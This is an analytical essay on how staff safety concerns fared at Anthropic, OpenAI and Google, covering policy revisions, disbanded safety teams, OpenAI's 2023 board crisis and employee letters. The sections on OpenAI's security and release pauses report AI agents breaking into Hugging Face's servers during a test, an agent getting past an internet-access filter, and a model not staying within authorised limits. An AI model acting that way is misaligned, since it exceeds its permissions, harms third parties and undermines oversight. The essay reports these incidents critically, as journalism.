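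A change in May 2025 is harder to judge. Anthropic's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, includes protection against theft of its models. Originally, this protection did not have to stop highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover all sophisticated insiders, and any insiders working for a foreign state. It argued that the weapons risk at this level came mostly from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that theft was less likely to lead to this. That argument is specific enough for a security specialist to dispute. But Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect and had to start meeting the requirement.

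The log also includes changes that strengthen oversight. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### The pledge to pause

The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 dropped the implied pledge to pause. The company justified this partly with its argument about reckless competitors.

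Anthropic also explained in its announcement of version 3.0 (2026) that its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before the results are in.

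Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. This mostly had not happened, because the evidence was so uncertain and governments were more interested in growth and competitiveness. Some of the safeguards Anthropic might need later also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, a research organisation, had described a level of security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

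The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the original policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version extended this to cases where another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider's personal defence of the change, also says that the company could always revise the policy, although readers could easily think it had bound itself.

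Williams and Freund accept much of this, but they think Anthropic lost a valuable way to convince others that the danger was serious. A pause would have been believable because it would have hurt the company. A risk report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead will not have that effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without publishing more in return, and note that Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work.

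The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the new approach as releasing models whenever the company finds its own arguments reasonable. Like Williams and Freund, he would rather the company openly weaken a promise than break it, but being honest about the change does not fully make up for losing what the original rule was supposed to do.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can argue convincingly that the risks are contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. It has also written that it may pause in other circumstances. The promises depend on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic revised in July 2026.

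A model counts as highly capable if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. For the second test, Anthropic looks for progress at about twice the normal rate. The July revision dealt with the case where AI speeds up research but other things slow it down.

As a hypothetical example, suppose models have been improving ninefold each year, and without AI's help they would now improve only threefold. AI's help keeps the improvement at ninefold. AI has therefore doubled the rate of progress, because ninefold improvement would otherwise take two years. But the overall pace is the same as before, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

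Anthropic uses this definition because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace gives less reason to expect that. The definition is sensible for that purpose but less suitable as the trigger for a delay, since a company where AI already does half the work of making progress might need more caution even if the pace looks normal.

When Anthropic dropped the pledge, it changed what staff can report as a breach. Under the old policy, an employee who thought the safeguards were inadequate could report that the company was about to break its promise. Under the new one, she would often have to argue that the benefits do not justify the risks. That is a disagreement about judgement, so she would need to raise it in her feedback on the risk report instead of alleging a breach. There is no public sign that Anthropic made the change to get rid of a particular staff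 objection.

### Security and monitoring warnings at OpenAI

Current and former OpenAI employees say some staff warnings reached the company's leaders but did not change enough in time. The longest-running example concerns security. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that, before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, some employees were already warning top leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access the company's technology too easily. The Indian Express carried the Reuters investigation in November 2026.

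One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see details of many unrelated projects. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after a hacker took details about GPT-4. Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the closed environments (sandboxes) where researchers test new models.

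Some staff concluded that leadership cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said that much of its most sensitive work is kept in separate stores with strict controls, and that the shared store does not contain the numerical values that determine how its models behave. OpenAI says the intruder in the 2023 hack saw only Slack channels open to the whole company.

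In August 2026, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. In July, outside researchers had broken into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared code store. The timing suggests that these intrusions, and the Hugging Face breach the same month, did more to prompt the move than years of complaints. But OpenAI had taken some action earlier, hiring a new head of information security in October 2024. Earlier warnings may also have made the August decision easier, because people already knew what needed fixing.

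In mid-July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration …* (2026).

Months earlier, two employees had reportedly told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which members of Congress cite this account from the New York Times. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its answer to an earlier letter.

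If the account is accurate, the employees reached executives who could have changed the tests, and the executives gave a reason for their answer. As reported, though, they explained only why the company was in a hurry, whereas the head of research told Dana why the harm she feared was unlikely. The executives may have said more than the one-sentence summary includes, or they may have believed that the existing monitoring was good enough.

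Better monitoring might well have helped. In late October, OpenAI announced that when it replayed the incident with its new monitors, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The engineers who built those monitors could have known what happened in July, which weakens this evidence. Even so, a warning about monitoring can deserve action without predicting a particular break-in.

We also hear about such warnings mostly after something has gone wrong. For every employee who was right about monitoring, others may have asked for a delay that would have prevented nothing. Executives cannot tell in advance which warnings are right, but they can ask how much work it would take to check. Having someone examine the monitoring for a week would have taken much less work than redesigning all the tests.

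### Findings that stopped work

In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models …* (2026), instead linked the wider pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed US government websites. In their letter of 29 October, as Constantin reports it, the lawmakers treated that pause as still in force.

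OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company's own testing seems to have changed the release decision, at a time when the company was preparing to sell shares.

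The public does not know whether any executives resisted these decisions, or how hard staff had to argue for them. After July, regulators and members of Congress were also watching OpenAI, which would have made caution easier to defend. But the testers of GPT-6.1 Astra could also show executives something the model had done, which the two employees who warned about monitoring could not. People who complain that a model is poorly monitored often have no such example, because the company has not been watching closely enough to find one.

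## Safety teams moved, dissolved or denied resources

Safety staff depend partly on leadership for the means to show executives an alarming example. A test needs a model, computing power, and someone assigned to run it. Leadership controls all three, so it can end a dispute by withholding any of them, without addressing the concern.

Suppose Dana suspects that a new model gives dangerous laboratory instructions about once in every 1,000 attempts. If she has enough computing time for 3,000 attempts, she has a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If her manager cuts that time by 90%, she can make only 300 attempts, and her chance falls to 26%. She would then probably report, truthfully, that she had found nothing. The launch goes ahead without anyone telling her that she is wrong or that the danger is acceptable.

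Leadership could get the same result in other ways. If Dana receives the model a week before launch instead of a month, she may not finish her tests. If she starts reporting to the head of product, her request for a delay has to get past someone who wants to launch on time. If the company dissolves her team and moves her elsewhere, asking for a delay may no longer be anyone's job. These changes can also have innocent explanations, since most teams want more computing power than they get and growing companies reorganise often.

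### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, co-led by Jan Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team four years to solve the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

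The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by that date. The promise would cover 2,000 of them, and if the company later had 50,000 chips, those 2,000 would be 4% of the total.

The words "over the next four years" were also ambiguous. A person familiar with the team's work told Kahn (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024) that nobody had explained whether they meant 20% in every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. In the example, these readings would give the team 2,000 chips throughout, 500 throughout, or as few as 100 until the summer of 2026. Under the last reading, OpenAI could give the team almost nothing for three years and still claim to be keeping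 its promise.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%. Kahn gives no exact figure, so we cannot tell whether the team got even the 5% a year that a milder reading would require. The team drew on the company's ordinary computing budget, which leadership reassessed every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but the sources said leadership routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

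People who could grant these requests did answer them, but each refusal settled only one request. Leadership could keep refusing, quarter after quarter, without having to announce or defend a decision to give the team less than it had expected.

The public does not know how often leadership refused other teams' requests. If leadership turned down product teams just as often, the refusals would mainly show that chips were scarce. Still, a public promise backed the Superalignment team's requests. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, although one of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

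Sutskever's position may have mattered as much as the promise. In November 2023 he voted as a director to remove Sam Altman. After Altman returned, Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said he no longer played any part in running the team, and had been the only person on it with enough influence to win arguments about computing power. Five of them said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, while another said the team had been short from the start. If the five are right, the team may have suffered for Sutskever's vote, or it may simply have lost its best advocate.

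Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his long-running disagreement with leadership over the company's priorities had reached a "breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever, by contrast, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) that was "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

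Leike's account deserves some caution because he had lost an argument. Kahn's sources support him on computing power, but they spoke anonymously, saying they feared for their jobs or their shares. Some may also have been on the losing side.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining staff that it was disbanding the team and giving them other jobs in the company. It put co-founder John Schulman in charge of alignment research. By late August he had left too, along with several other safety researchers, according to Fortune (2024).

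Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and agreed that the company had to keep "elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". But they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways of making future ones safe. Their position is a serious one, because researchers can learn things from a real system that they would not have guessed in advance. The risk is that methods for controlling much more capable systems take years to develop and will not be ready if work starts only when those systems exist. As Kahn reports it, the reply did not address the missing computing power, and it came only after Leike had resigned.

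OpenAI's leaders later said the company was still upholding the 20% commitment, which they described as covering safety work across the whole company. The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI dedicated the computing power to a problem rather than to a team, and expected "many teams to contribute". But it introduced the new team and the 20% in the same sentence, so people could reasonably conclude that the computing power was for that team. The broader commitment is also much easier to meet, because it would count work such as testing a product before release, which OpenAI would have had to do anyway.

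### OpenAI's mission alignment team

In September 2024, four months after its Superalignment team ended, OpenAI created a smaller group under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By February 2026, OpenAI had disbanded this group too and moved the group's seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and wrote that he would study how the world will change in response to AI.

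*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI said the team's other members were doing similar work in their new roles, but that a spokesperson could not say where in the company they had gone. The spokesperson may not have had a list of the new assignments, but if the work has continued, somebody at OpenAI should be able to say who is responsible for it.

There is no public sign that a dispute came before this decision. The news broke in a week when CNN was reporting a run of resignations from AI companies, some with public warnings, so it was easy to assume the change was related. The seven people affected, whose job was to promote a mission, may have had little power before the change, and some of them may have more influence inside a product team than they had before.

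### Google's responsibility team

In late August 2026, Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was moving about 90 people from Google DeepMind, the division that builds its Gemini models, into global affairs, which runs lobbying and public policy. The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect users psychologically. According to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a newsletter item summarising Woo's report, staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and leave them knowing less about what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

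Google said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. Helen King, DeepMind's vice president for responsibility, also gave assurances about access, computing power and headcount, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. King addressed the staff's fears more directly than Google's general explanation did. Both the iXBT article and Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* relay the Journal's report. Much of the public account therefore comes from one newspaper, though it had seen the internal email announcing the change.

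The transfer was part of a wider reorganisation planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu had just taken over the day-to-day running of DeepMind from Demis Hassabis, who discussed the change in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. New leaders often rearrange the teams below them. Google also left some safety work where it was, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg still leads its technical AGI safety teams, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026).

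There is a reasonable case for moving testers out of the division whose models they test, just as auditors should not work for the people they audit. But global affairs is an odd choice if the goal is independence, because its lobbyists have to present Google well to governments, and a finding that Gemini could help someone build a weapon would make that harder.

Distance from model development also has practical drawbacks, which Google once recognised. In April 2024 it moved other responsible-AI teams in the opposite direction, from its research division into DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", as it explained in *Building for our AI future*. Different teams may belong in different parts of the company, and Google may have learned something in the two years between the moves. But someone at Google should be able to explain why closeness mattered in 2024 and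 matters less now.

Google's Responsible Innovation team worked in global affairs, checking internal projects against the company's AI principles, but its position there did not protect it from reorganisation. Early in 2024 the team lost its leader and Google restructured it, according to *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details.

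### Comparing a team before and after

An ordinary reorganisation changes where people work, while a loss of standing leaves them less able to find a problem or get anyone to act on it. To tell one from the other, we can compare five things before and after the change:

- Reporting line: who manages the team, and does that person gain from a quick launch or a favourable result?
- Power to delay a release: can the team hold up a launch, or make someone senior justify going ahead?
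- Access to unreleased models: how early does the team get a model, and how much can it see of the way the model works?
- Computing budget: how much does the team receive, and how often does leadership grant its requests compared with other teams'?
- Named new owner: if the team no longer exists, who is now responsible for its work?

A new reporting line is weak evidence by itself, because the new boss may be a better advocate for the team. It is more worrying if the team can no longer delay a launch, see models early or run its tests, and nobody else has gained those powers. Such losses are harder to notice when nobody is responsible for the work, because no one is assigned to report them.

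A before-and-after comparison of a safety team's resources should start from a date before the dispute began. If we compared the Superalignment team's computing power in the week before its dissolution with the week after, we might find little difference, because by most accounts the team was already short of chips.

| | Superalignment before dissolution | After May 2024 | Google's team in DeepMind | After the 2026 transfer |
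|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Co-led by the chief scientist, a director until November 2023 | Members reassigned; their managers not public | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |
| Power to delay a release | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Access to unreleased models | Not public | Not public | Extent not public | King gave assurances; result not public |
| Computing budget | Far below 20%, according to Kahn's sources | Not public; OpenAI says it is keeping its promise across the company | Not public | King gave assurances; result not public |
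| Named owner of the work | Sutskever and Leike | Schulman, who had left by late August 2024 | The responsibility team | The same team |

The Superalignment team probably did lose standing, but most of the evidence concerns the months before OpenAI dissolved it. Kahn's sources describe repeated refusals, and Sutskever had stopped taking part by the end of 2023. The dissolution itself is harder to interpret, because a company might sensibly merge a team of 25 into a larger one after both its leaders had left. OpenAI also put someone new in charge of the team's work, although he stayed only a few months. The team worked on future systems, and there is no public evidence that it could ever delay a release, so we cannot say it lost that power.

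At Google, the reporting line has changed, but someone is still responsible for the work. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes an internal council, co-chaired by King, that evaluates the division's research and projects. No public information shows whether, before the transfer, the council could stop a launch, or what part the 90 staff play in it now.

The staff's fears about access are plausible, but both those fears and King's assurances were predictions. Team members could check who was right by comparing how many days they had with the last Gemini model before its launch with how many they get with the next one.

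## Appeals to the board, to colleagues and to outsiders

Staff may have reason to go past a manager who made the decision they object to or who has stopped answering them. The same is true when everyone has treated them well but their manager lacks the authority to help. Suppose Google's testers get a week less to test the next Gemini model than they had for the last one. Their new managers in global affairs may sympathise but be unable to help, because another division controls the model.

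Suppose also that the head of research had refused Dana's request for a three-week delay without giving a reason. She could write to a director, who could ask the chief executive to explain the launch, and the board could stop it. Few directors can judge whether an amateur could follow a laboratory procedure, so they are more likely to ask whether the executives told them about Dana's results. The argument would then be about the executives' honesty, a more serious matter than her original complaint.

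If 600 colleagues joined Dana, the company could not easily punish them all. Most of them would not have read her tests, though, so a letter they could all sign would probably ask for something broader, such as independent testing before every launch. That may be a better demand than hers, but an executive could answer it with a general promise and still launch Dana's model on time.

Outsiders can apply pressure that staff cannot. A journalist can embarrass a company, and a regulator may be able to demand documents or go to court. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to contain the experimental systems involved in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disputes the allegation, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. There is no public sign that staff prompted the lawsuit.

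Taking a dispute outside the company damages trust within it, even when the law protects the person who does it. Executives who learn that Dana has spoken to a reporter may stop sending her early results, because they cannot know what she will pass on next. If they restrict everybody's access, even colleagues who agree with her about the model may resent what she did.

### What reached OpenAI's directors in 2023

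In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its power to overrule the chief executive, then gave way within days. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit, and when it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in control so that the mission would come before investors' returns. By the autumn of 2023 the board had six members. Three worked at the company: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The others were Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, and the technology entrepreneurs Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

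Sutskever had concluded that Altman should not run the company. He sent secret memos to three other directors that autumn, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz (opening reposted by ephektikoi in *Link*). He told one director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button". According to the New Yorker's account, as relayed by Zvi in *OpenAI #16* on the blog thezvi, Sutskever had collected about seventy pages of Slack messages as evidence against Altman and Brockman and sent them as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman.

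The chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had also told the board about problems with Altman's management, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). The article appeared in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 and is based on the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Two of the company's most senior people had therefore raised concerns with directors who could act on them.

Several of these people later gave evidence under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and Brockman, which went to trial in spring 2026. Musk, who had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, accused them of turning a charity into a moneymaking business. McCauley testified that the directors had "buckets of concerns", including resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior leaders. They had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati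 said in a recorded deposition that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)).

The allegation most directly related to safety involves OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed risky releases before launch. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the board's review, and that what he told her was wrong. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it did not need one. Both accounts are probably about the same model.

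An expert witness for Musk, the law professor David Schizer, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. That seems right, because directors can't oversee safety reviews if they can't rely on what they are told about them. But Schizer was assuming that Molo's version was true, and Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. Murati's testimony is also better evidence that Altman's statement was wrong than that he knew it was, since he could have misunderstood a lawyer.

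Toner's best-known complaint is weaker. She said in 2024 that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, answered that the model behind ChatGPT had already been out for eight months, and that ChatGPT was a research project whose success nobody could have foreseen (The Decoder). This reasonably explains why Altman might not have thought the launch worth mentioning, but it does less to address the wider complaint about a pattern of conduct.

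Altman denies that he is dishonest. When Molo asked him in court whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied, "I believe so." Asked whether people he had done business with had called him a liar, he said he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A law firm that OpenAI hired after the crisis concluded that the board had not needed to dismiss him.

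The advisory jury sided with Altman, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk had sued over what OpenAI did with its charitable mission, so the verdict does not show whether Altman misled his directors.

### The dismissal and the staff letter

On 17 November 2023 Altman joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had voted to fire him. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave staff no example they could check.

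The directors had understandably worked in secret, because if they had asked many employees about Altman or consulted Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, he would probably have heard and could have organised against them. But the secrecy left almost everyone affected by the decision unprepared for it. The people who now had to choose a side had not seen Sutskever's seventy pages, and his use of disappearing messages would have made the pages harder to share.

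Altman could speak to staff more freely than the directors could. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard second-hand reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Altman says he meant to accept his dismissal until others started to fight it. Farrow and Marantz describe him as more active, going home to San Francisco and setting up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He told them he kept advising others to relax, and also that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day.

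Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, stayed in touch with Altman. He texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Fortune (2026).

Within days, 95% of the staff had signed the letter threatening to leave unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Murati signed first, and Sutskever signed three days after telling Altman he was fired.

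Murati testified that she backed Altman's return because she believed the company was at catastrophic risk of falling apart, according to Particle.news' *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. She had not necessarily changed her mind about him. Other employees may have reasoned the same way, and a threat like this can gather support from people who privately agree with the board.

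Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher thinks the directors were right. Staying at OpenAI is worth 100 to her if most of her colleagues stay, but only 10 if they leave and the company collapses. A job at Microsoft is worth 60. Staying is better only if she thinks there is more than about a 56% chance that most colleagues will stay, since 0.56 × 100 + 0.44 × 10 is roughly 60. Each new signature lowers her estimate. Once it falls below 56%, she has a reason to sign too, and her signature lowers the estimates of undecided colleagues.

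The 95% figure therefore shows that few employees expected OpenAI to survive without Altman or wanted their names missing from the letter. It is weaker evidence of how many thought he had been honest with the board. Many employees no doubt thought the directors were wrong, and they had been given little reason to think otherwise. Employees also owned shares that a collapse could have made worthless.

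Four days after the dismissal, the board agreed to take Altman back. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been in close contact with Altman and others at OpenAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* describe him as instrumental in reinstating Altman and choosing a new board. Toner and McCauley left the board. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that Toner later said a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic.

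### A decision that others will not accept

OpenAI's board had the undisputed legal power to dismiss its chief executive, but it didn't control most of what made the company valuable, which was the knowledge of its staff and the computing power it got from Microsoft. A board in that position can enforce an unpopular decision only if enough people stay, or if it is willing to let the company fail.

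The directors of a nonprofit can sometimes justify letting it fail, because they have a duty to its mission and it has no owners to profit from it. Letting OpenAI fail would probably not have served its mission, because the same researchers would have carried on with similar work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority over them. This is partly why the staff's threat to leave was so effective.

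Boards may still be able to overrule a popular chief executive. The directors might have done better with a fuller explanation, a successor who was prepared to hold out, or an agreement with Microsoft in advance, but we cannot know from one case which of these mattered most. A board that nearly everyone opposes also doesn't deserve to win merely because it acted in the name of safety, and staff have a fair claim to know the reasons for a decision that could destroy their company.

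The problem also occurs at for-profit companies. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI developers use, announced on 12 November 2026 that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive, but he soon returned. The Mint column *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* said Nvidia's directors had lost credibility as quickly as OpenAI's did.

In November 2026, Nilay Patel asked Toner on The Verge's Decoder podcast whether she would vote the same way again. She said of course she would, and that the directors had known it would be painful. She also argued that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, and that more people with more points of view should take part (Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026)). She has her own record to defend, but her argument against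 depending on one person would hold even if she had misjudged Altman. The events of 2023 also suggest that a governance structure needs the support of the people working under it, and OpenAI's was designed mainly to resist investors.

For safety staff, the most lasting effect may have been that different directors would hear their next concern. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she worried the new directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the ones they replaced. Her team studied the risks of very capable AI, including a few companies controlling too much of it. She left after OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was dissolving the team.

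OpenAI has since added a director with that kind of experience, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined the nonprofit's board and its Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. He wrote that there was a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon, and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). A researcher with worrying test results could now expect at least one director to understand them. If the board acted on the results against the wishes of most of the staff, it could still face the same threat as in 2023.

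### Three letters from staff

The employees who signed the 2023 letter wanted their chief executive back and could threaten to leave together. Groups of staff with concerns about safety or military use have usually been smaller and have asked for things executives were less willing to grant.

| | "Right to Warn" | Google staff appeal | "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2024 | 2026 | July 2026 |
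| Signatories | 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 600 Google employees | Over 1,100 at launch, later 1,386, from several developers |
| Who had to act | AI companies | Google | The US government |
| Demand | Freedom to warn about risks without punishment | No classified work for the Pentagon | Pace the development of AI |
| Result | Some changes at OpenAI, partly begun before the letter | Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies |

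The first letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on 4 June 2024, less than three weeks after Sutskever and Jan Leike had left OpenAI. It had only 13 signatories, several of them anonymous. Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported that they warned the public about the dangers of advanced AI. Their demands, however, were about procedure. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support open criticism.

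The signatories' fourth demand, and the hardest to accept, was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. A company that agreed would let its employees judge when those channels had failed and which secrets were about risk. The signatories accepted that staff should protect trade secrets and go public only when no adequate channel existed. Still, an executive could reasonably fear that one mistaken employee would do irreversible damage.

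The letter's effect is hard to judge. By the time it appeared, OpenAI had already opened its anonymous reporting line and was removing the clauses that stopped former employees from criticising it, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's 2026 policy still described no direct appeal to the board's committee. The thirteen signatories, many of whom had already left, could threaten a company with little beyond embarrassment. Public anger over the clauses may have had more effect than the letter.

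About 600 Google employees opposed letting the Pentagon use the company's AI for classified work. In early May 2026, the Pentagon confirmed that it had reached agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI on what it called lawful operational use of AI. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher who resigned over the deal, says senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign. He also says that the contract contains no restrictions against "killer robots or mass AI spying" (Kanchwala (2026), in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*). The Pentagon's description implies that the law sets the limits, and Turner objects that the law does not forbid enough.

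Turner says he also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways of overseeing its use, and sent it to Demis Hassabis, who was then running DeepMind. By his account, experts in military and surveillance law praised it, but the senior policy staff who received it did nothing with it before Google signed. If that is accurate, he reached someone who could have changed the decision and never got a reasoned answer. Google's executives may have considered the proposal without telling him, but he would have had no way to know.

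Google had given way over Project Maven in 2018, when thousands of employees protested. In 2026 there were only 600 names, a tiny share of Google's workforce, which may partly explain the different result. Competition probably mattered too. Three large rivals were making similar agreements, so Google's leaders could argue that refusing would lose them the business without keeping AI out of classified work. Staff could answer that Google would at least not be taking part, and that its refusal might have made it easier for others to refuse, though neither side's argument is easy to test now.

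"Pacing the Frontier" had more than twice as many signatories as the Google appeal, drawn from several companies. One of them, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, described it as asking the US government to pace AI development. In a remark quoted by Zvi, she guessed that the 1,386 signatories made up 8–10% of everyone employed at the leading developers. If her guess is roughly right, about nine in ten employees did not sign. Some of them must have disagreed, while others may have been too busy or too cautious, or may never have seen the letter.

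The signatories asked for something their employers could also support. An executive who accepts Anthropic's argument against one company pausing on its own can still honestly ask the government to slow all developers down. By endorsing the letter, the two companies also made it safer for their staff to sign, and may have made it harder for other companies to call the idea extreme.

### When leadership agrees

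A letter that leadership resists at least produces a clear result. Google's staff asked the company not to do something but it went ahead, so each of them can decide whether to drop the matter, keep pressing or leave.

When leadership joins a staff appeal, it is harder to tell what the staff have won. Endorsing the letter "Pacing the Frontier" did not commit Anthropic and OpenAI to slowing down before the government acted, so they could keep training larger models without contradicting themselves. A researcher who thinks her company should slow down before the government acts still disagrees with its leadership, but her disagreement has become harder to explain to outsiders, who have heard that both sides want the same thing.

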